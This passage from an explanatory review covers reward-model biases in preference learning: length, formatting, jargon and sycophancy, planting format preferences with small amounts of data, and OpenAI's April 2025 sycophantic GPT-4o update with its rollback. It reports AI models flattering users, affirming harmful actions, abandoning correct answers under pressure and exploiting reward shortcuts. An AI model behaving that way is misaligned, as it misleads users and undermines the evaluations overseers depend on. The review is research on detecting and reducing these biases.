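When a, b and β all equal 1, average length and average confidence are both 0.5, so the policy writes somewhat longer and more confident answers than the reference model. Setting a to zero removes length from the reward. Average length then falls to −0.5, as intended, but average confidence doubles to 1, even though the reward for confidence has not changed. The reward for length had been limiting confidence, because long answers tended to contain hedges.

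Removing length from the reward can help or hurt users, depending on how length relates to quality. If quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length and none with confidence, the removal lowers average quality by 0.3. If the correlation with length is −0.3 instead, average quality rises by 0.3. Both cases look the same on a fixed set of test answers, where the reward's weight is zero on length and still 1 on confidence.

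### Five outcomes and a dependence on test data

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. The class depends on whether true quality changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

| | Quality rises | Quality stays the same | Quality falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other spurious features stay put | Successful mitigation | No effective change | Overcorrection |
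| Another spurious feature moves | Contaminated success | Neutral bias substitution | Harmful bias substitution |

They treat neutral and harmful substitution as one class, for a total of five classes. A separate label covers corrections whose class changes when developers estimate the reliance using different test data, such as human instead of machine judgements.

Overcorrection may happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would help. It may also happen because the feature carried real information, as length often does, so that removing any of it lowers quality. Trying several correction strengths can show which cause applies. Lamparth and colleagues interpret their λ = 8 runs as a case of harmful substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality.

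The definition of "substitution" is broader than the name suggests, because it counts movement of another spurious feature in either direction. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5 in the example above, removing length would lower average confidence from 1.5 to 1. The policy would then exploit both biases less, yet the correction would count as substitution unless quality rose. Lamparth and colleagues use an example of this kind in their main proof. Reversing the sign of one correlation would fix the example, so the problem is in the definition, not the theorem. But classifying a correction as substitution doesn't by itself show that one bias has replaced another.

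### What scores on fixed answers cannot show

The theorem covers scores calculated on a fixed set of test answers, such as how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. Developers cannot use any such score to distinguish a successful correction from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every test answer.

The proof changes only the reference model from which training starts. The test answers, the original reward and the corrected reward stay the same, so every score on the test answers does too. When the reference model's longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality, removing length from the reward raises quality by 0.5 if β is 1. When the correlation is +0.5, the same correction lowers quality by 0.5. Adding a correlation between length and a second spurious feature produces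 the remaining classes.

The proof shows only that misleading cases exist, so test scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment on ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with how well the reward model picked answers, and at 0.61 with the results of PPO. The proof also assumes that the test answers do not come from the reference model. If they do, a developer who knows β can reweight them to estimate what the optimized policy will do, but the estimate becomes unreliable when that policy prefers answers that the reference model rarely writes.

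Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of rewards. If a correction halves all differences in reward, every ranking stays the same, but training behaves as if the KL coefficient β had doubled, and the policy moves less. A developer might then credit the correction with an improvement that a stronger KL penalty would also have produced.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a successful mitigation. Five showed a drop in quality in at least one setting, including those by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues. For two of the five, the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' retests. Twelve others reported better results from the optimized policy but didn't measure other relevant spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the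 correction's effect on the policy's quality. Many of these corrections may well have worked despite the missing measurements. None of the 30 works measured how confident the optimized policy sounded, even though length corrections are likely to affect confidence.

### Testing the optimized model

The remedy is to examine answers from the policy that the corrected reward produces. A developer can get these answers with a short run of reinforcement learning or with best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The developer then repeats the procedure with the original reward and compares the answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the change in quality and the changes in the other spurious features are enough to identify the class. This result is nearly automatic, since those changes define the classes, but developers can use it to decide what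 to measure.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Sycophancy should be tracked because answers that endorsed a person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, in a sample of 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of reward scores, and repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. Whoever judges quality should use different criteria from the reward model, or the test may repeat the reward model's mistakes.

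Such a test covers only the features someone chose to measure. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who looked only at answer length and MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no loss of accuracy, because the damage appeared only in the TriviaQA results.

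## Lists, emojis, jargon and vague answers: style biases in preference models

Besides length, style features such as bullet points, bold type, technical vocabulary and flattery can sway a reward model. Researchers study them in *preference models*, a term that covers both reward models and general-purpose language models that judge which of two answers is better. Like length, these features are not always spurious. For example, a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow.

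### Formatting in winning answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often preferred and rejected answers used particular formats. Their datasets included human votes from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4's judgements from AlpacaEval. The table gives the percentage of answers with each format, first for preferred answers and then for rejected ones.

| Format | Human votes | GPT-4's judgements |
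|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6 vs 4.5 | 42.8 vs 16.8 |
| Lists | 38.8 vs 31.7 | 61.7 vs 50.0 |
| Emojis | 0.73 vs 0.62 | 1.99 vs 1.40 |
| Links | 1.20 vs 1.08 | 1.58 vs 1.32 |

Bold text and lists were more common in preferred answers for both people and GPT-4, and the gap for bold text was much wider for GPT-4 than for people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also prefers emojis and links while people do not, but the human votes also slightly favor both.

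These counts do not show that formatting caused the choices. Preferred answers were also longer, and stronger models may use more formatting. To isolate the effect of each format, the researchers collected 200 answers that contained it and made a version of each with only the format removed. They then measured how often a preference model chose the version with the format, counting a tie as half a win. The table gives some of the results in percent.

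| Preference model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

All five models favoured bold text, but they differed widely on emojis and links. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that another team had retrained to remove several other biases, favoured lists more strongly than the original. GPT-4's figure of 75.8% for lists is uncertain, because GPT-4 called 53% of those pairs a tie and the detailed results work out to 71%. Zhang and colleagues did not show these pairs to people, so there is no human figure for comparison.

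The percentages show which version a model prefers, but not how strongly. A reward model that adds only 0.01 points for bold text will choose the bold version of every answer when nothing else differs. A slight tendency in the training data can therefore produce a lopsided percentage. In FsfairX's training data, emojis appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, yet the model chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

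The effect sometimes reversed a decision. GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about a building's shadow and chose the one with slightly more rigorous notation. When the researchers added bold text to the other solution, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much data it takes to create such a bias. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's ratings, and removed every pair that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain one, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

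| Planted pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the largest share in the table is at most about 500 pairs. The linear equation from the hotel experiment helps explain why so few were enough. Suppose that in a share p of the pairs, the chosen answer has bold text and the rejected one does not, and that no other pair contains bold text. The average difference μ_s and the average square Σ_ss then both equal p. If bold text is uncorrelated with the causal features, its weight in a reward model is

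θ_s = 2μ_s / Σ_ss = 2p / p = 2

The share cancels, so a rare format that always goes with the better answer ends up with the same weight as a common one. A smaller share only slows training toward that weight, which fits the gradual rise in the table after a single pass through the data. Removing the other formatted pairs also mattered, because ordinary pairs in which the bold answer lost would have lowered μ_s and raised Σ_ss.

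### How formatting spread to the policy

The researchers next used a reward model with both planted biases (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs) to select answers from a Llama 3 model. As the number of candidates per prompt rose from one to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both formats also became more common under a reward model without planted pairs.

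Training had a larger effect. The table compares policies that started from the same SFT model, which rarely used bold text.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

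Both forms of DPO used the same 60,000 prompts. In the three-round version, the policy generated new answers before each round and the reward model ranked them, so any increase in formatting carried over into the next round's training data.

Zhang and colleagues did not report the same three-round training with a reward model trained without planted data. However, another team had trained the same SFT model over several rounds of DPO with an ordinary reward model, and the resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. The use of bold text can therefore grow in this way without planted data.

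It is unclear whether the formatting made the answers worse. Win rates rose, but the GPT-4 judge favours bold text, and correcting for length does not remove that bias. Accuracy on school mathematics, which does not depend on a judge's preferences, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with three rounds of DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO.

Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data. The reward model trained on the rest had almost no preference for either format, but its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training a reward model to score quality and formatting separately. That model also showed little preference for either format, and its safety accuracy was 82.9%.

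### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also had people judge counterfactual pairs. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

To make a pair, GPT-4o rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare these two rewrites with each other so that both versions contain GPT-4o's writing habits. If they compared a rewrite with the original answer, those habits would differ along with the chosen feature.

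They made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements of each pair. They then compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs from a collection called Skywork. They used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

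A model can have the same skew as people and still pick different answers in individual pairs. If people prefer the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs, a model that picks at random will have about the same skew, but its miscalibration will be about 50%. The reward models' miscalibration for sycophancy was 40.6%, not much better than random picking.

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and lowest for structure, at 12.6%. These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, because people could call a pair a tie, whereas a reward model almost always scores one answer higher. The formula counts a tie as choosing the version with less of the feature.

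### Why the reward models seem to exaggerate

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices in these pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length alone, the figures were −0.09 and +0.67. People slightly preferred answers with less of these features, while the model clearly preferred answers with more, so it had not learned what people value.

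The training data partly explain these biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to use features with such small advantages as a shortcut, and the researchers think the models came to rely on these features much more than the raters did.

Some of this apparent exaggeration may come from counting a reward model's choices instead of measuring differences in score. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a difference of only 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model that had learned exactly this difference would still choose the answer with jargon every time if the answers were otherwise equal.

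That effect cannot explain why the model preferred features that people disliked. Exaggeration also does not explain the result for length, because length correlated about as weakly with the training labels as with the human judgements of the test pairs. Longer answers in the training data may have had other features that raters liked. The longer rewrites may also contain more information. In the paper's example about exercise, the longer version adds a recommended duration and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone.

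### Counterfactual data augmentation

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a remedy called *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds training pairs in which only the rejected answer has the suspicious feature. They start with a preference pair in which neither answer has the feature and use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer is unchanged and still labeled as preferred.

The paper's sample answers about the benefits of exercise can illustrate this for jargon. Suppose the chosen answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress," and the rejected one is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to include the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The new pair teaches the reward model that technical vocabulary does not make the weaker answer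 better.

The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, for which miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so penalizing these features moved the models away from human judgements. Tie training is meant to avoid this kind of overcorrection.

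The researchers then trained on length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' skew toward jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Their skew toward length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human figure of 33.7%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

The vagueness result calls for some caution because the questions required expertise and the researchers judged those pairs themselves. GPT-4o rewrote answers for both training and testing, so the models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's particular kind of jargon or vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the effect of the correction on the answers users would receive is unknown.

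### Searching for biases in a whole dataset

An earlier method, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), estimates the effects of many features together, whereas counterfactual pairs test one named feature at a time. *SEAL* used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression then approximated the reward model's scores by a weighted sum of these labels, much like Lamparth and colleagues' measure of linear reliance, with a separate constant for each prompt. The weight on a label, called the *feature imprint*, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other labels stay the same.

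Revel and colleagues compared a reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version not trained on it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had therefore strengthened an intended feature and weakened an unintended one, though eloquence was still associated with higher scores. Eloquence itself may not have raised the scores, because eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the 19 labels miss. The method also depends on someone listing the right features, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not systematically find new ones.

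Newer methods can generate the list of possible biases automatically. Several use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the difference between the two answers in each pair. They extracted 32 features per dataset and used a regression to estimate how each one affected an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

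This revealed preferences that probably nobody would have thought to test. In one dataset, recommending sustainable or eco-friendly options lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The subject was irrelevant to most of the prompts, and the raters did not seem to dislike it in itself, but a reward model trained on their labels might penalize it even when a user asks about it. In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, even when the request was harmful. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss of overall performance.

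Movva and colleagues examined preference data, but others have used internal features to change reward models directly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features, so a developer can change any feature's weight. *SteerRM* (2026) finds the features that respond to formatting and suppresses them without retraining. *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses which corrections to apply to each new dataset. The last two methods need someone to name the suspicious attributes first.

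In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in a leading Skywork reward model without examining its internals. They had a language model guess which features raised the reward, test the guesses on counterfactual pairs and refine the promising ones. They looked for features that raised the reward but made answers worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. On questions about made-up events, invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6% of the time. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, with less success.

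Such searches still produce many wrong guesses. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. After training, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both tests. They then built pairs from the biases they found, using the same method as counterfactual data augmentation, and these pairs made reward models harder to exploit on two benchmarks.

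Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models in *One Bias After Another* and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with preferences for the styles of particular models.

### Useful structure and decoration

Zhang and colleagues treat any departure from 50% as bias, but users may have good reasons to like structured answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements that support this objection. People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did (89.5% of the time), and the correction made the models agree with people less often. However, the prompt printed in the paper for removing structure instructs GPT-4o to remove agreeable language instead. If this is more than a printing error, the pairs did not isolate structure properly.

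Structure can improve the response to one request but be only a spurious sign of quality in another. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf, but they may break up an argument that needs connected prose. A preference for useful structure should therefore depend on the prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found this pattern for lists, which raised their reward model's scores on how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Bold text raised scores on both sets, which looks more like a general preference for decoration.

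In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the category of a news headline, and two models gave the same answer, "Arts & Culture", one of them in bold. GPT-4 preferred the bold version, although the bold type was only decoration, since it covered the whole answer and so highlighted nothing.

Human preference on matched pairs is better evidence of usefulness than a reward score, but it still measures approval. None of these studies tested usefulness more directly by checking whether readers find the information faster or make fewer mistakes when they follow the instructions.

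Movva and colleagues found that raters' preferences varied more on lists versus paragraphs than on any other feature in the dataset they examined. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, so a reward model that follows the majority will favor a format that these raters dislike. Giving each rater a separate weight for this one feature, learned from at most 16 of their conversations, made predictions of their other choices slightly but measurably more accurate.

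## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval mistaken for user intent

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' ratings. The new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. A user's rating should be closer to the user's intent than a contractor's guess, but it records only whether the user liked the answer at the time.

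### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company knew that something had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

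OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a fuller and more cautious account. OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

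OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. The ratings were also informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.4 points, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

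OpenAI's two accounts give no weights for the reward signals and no results from training without the new signal. The rollback can't show which change was responsible either, because it reversed all of them at once. OpenAI's view of the role the thumbs ratings played is therefore an informed judgement rather than an experimental finding.

### Tests that measured the same approval

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test sets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it.

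OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' ratings and released the update because of the ratings, which it later described as the wrong call.

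The company then promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is probably a better signal than an immediate thumbs-up, because users have time to discover that advice was bad. But it still measures approval, and some users never discover the mistake.

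### Earlier evidence from raters

Researchers had warned about this problem before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answer without giving a reason. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

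"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference data encourages sycophancy. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

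Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was lopsided because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

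Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes may have come more from ignorance than from a preference for agreement.

During reinforcement learning with a preference model, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

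### How a small bias grows in training

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

The bias enters through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, the bias is

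B = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the reward model scores agreeing answers B points higher than corrections on average. For example, if raters have a 55% chance of choosing the agreeing answer in every such comparison, B is 0.2.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits only approximately, agreement is still guaranteed the higher average reward if B is large compared with the reward model's error. This condition is fairly strict. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 55% preference meets it only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points.

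The next step is optimization. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the same average over the corrections. The best policy under the RLHF objective then agrees with probability

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimization, which is the inverse of β here.)

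Suppose the reference model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, every correction scores 0, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2. With β at 0.1, m₁/m₀ is e², or about 7.4, so the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to about 1.85. The model now agrees with false beliefs about 65% of the time, even though raters favoured agreement in only 55 of 100 comparisons.

The average reward can be misleading when optimization is strong. In a second example, nine of ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score −0.1, while the tenth is persuasive and scores 0.4. They average −0.05, and raters prefer the correction in 51% of comparisons. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees in each example, starting from 20%.

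| β | All agreeing answers score 0.2 | A few persuasive answers score 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 99% |

In the second example, weak optimization slightly reduces agreement, but strong optimization concentrates on the persuasive answers and makes agreement almost universal. A few excellent corrections could have the opposite effect. This sensitivity to the best answers of each kind may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results.

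Starting with a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference model agrees 1% of the time, the first reward with β at 0.1 raises this to 7%.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief:

penalty = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

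Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. In the first example, the penalty is 0.2 points for any β, and the policy again agrees 20% of the time. In the second example, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and 0.18 points at β = 0.1.

The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove any the model already had. To use it, developers need a way to detect when the model is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Applying the penalty to every prompt would push the model to contradict users who were right.

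The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to pick the best of several answers. It is unknown whether the penalty would preserve other qualities, and corrections for length have sometimes changed other biases.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from a set generated by a Llama 3 SFT model. Considering more candidates made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where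 agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style, which reward models could favour whether or not the response agrees with the user, and the researchers did not control for length. Agreeing with the user is also not a factual error when the user suggests the correct answer, as in one version on their list of prompts, or when the question asks for the model's favourite colour, as in one of their printed examples.

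### Sycophancy without biased raters

Preference training cannot be the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on versions of three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

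Three of those four increases came from OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on all three tests. SmolLM3 did not become more sycophantic on any of them, so the effect probably depends on the preference data. These models learned from prepared comparisons, not from live user ratings like those used in the GPT-4o update.

Replacing human raters with a judge model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

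They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values, chosen because emphasizing them was likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, but the difference was small, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9%. Another 20 randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and decreased it in others.

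### Whether users want agreement

Agreement is harder to classify than bold text, because changing it changes what the answer claims. Agreeing makes the answer better when the user is right and worse when the user is wrong, so its effect is causal in both cases. The shortcut is the general rule that agreeable answers are better. If users are right in 80% of the training prompts, a model that always agrees will be right 80% of the time.

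Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether raters reward agreement when it is appropriate. They used a judge model to label users' claims and score how agreeable each answer was. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
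|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters for Anthropic and for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. The researchers conclude that raters do not simply prefer flattery. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, which is hard to explain as a preference for accuracy.

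One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases the bias, because someone whose prompt contains a mistake is likely to still believe it when rating the answers. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT also come from the person who wrote the prompt. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

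Experiments on advice show more directly that people can like answers that don't benefit them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Participants still liked these answers, and in the 2025 preprint of the same title, people who received sycophantic answers rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

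People also choose sycophantic models when they can compare them with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

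Some users want comfort, and a model that offers it can be serving their intent. But feeling understood is different from receiving good advice, and a thumbs-up could reflect either. Also, nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two systems.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts that invite agreement. Without information about the user, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, a much older model.

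The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. These results are also relevant to the April incident because the update changed ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles were synthetic, so the experiment does not show how often real users encounter the problem.

Rankings also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance. Gemini 3 Flash reversed on 5.3% of topics and Mistral 7B on 55.7%, and more capable models generally reversed less often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) measured excessive validation of users in personal and work conflicts. Of ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among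 the highest. The two studies tested different Gemini models, but the contrast suggests that a model could hold its position and still be too quick to take the user's side.

A model can also score low on sycophancy by being cold. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) therefore scored models separately on whether they kept to the evidence and whether they acknowledged what the user had shared. A simulated user sent five messages in each of 500 scenarios and adapted the pressure to the model's replies. In one example, a user suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good answer acknowledges the user's frustration but says that the delay does not prove intent.

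The eight models in this test tended to give in under sustained pressure. When instructed to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive. A penalty for agreement could have the same effect if it also reduced the reward for sympathy, so developers need to measure both agreement and sympathy.

### When an automated grader replaces the user

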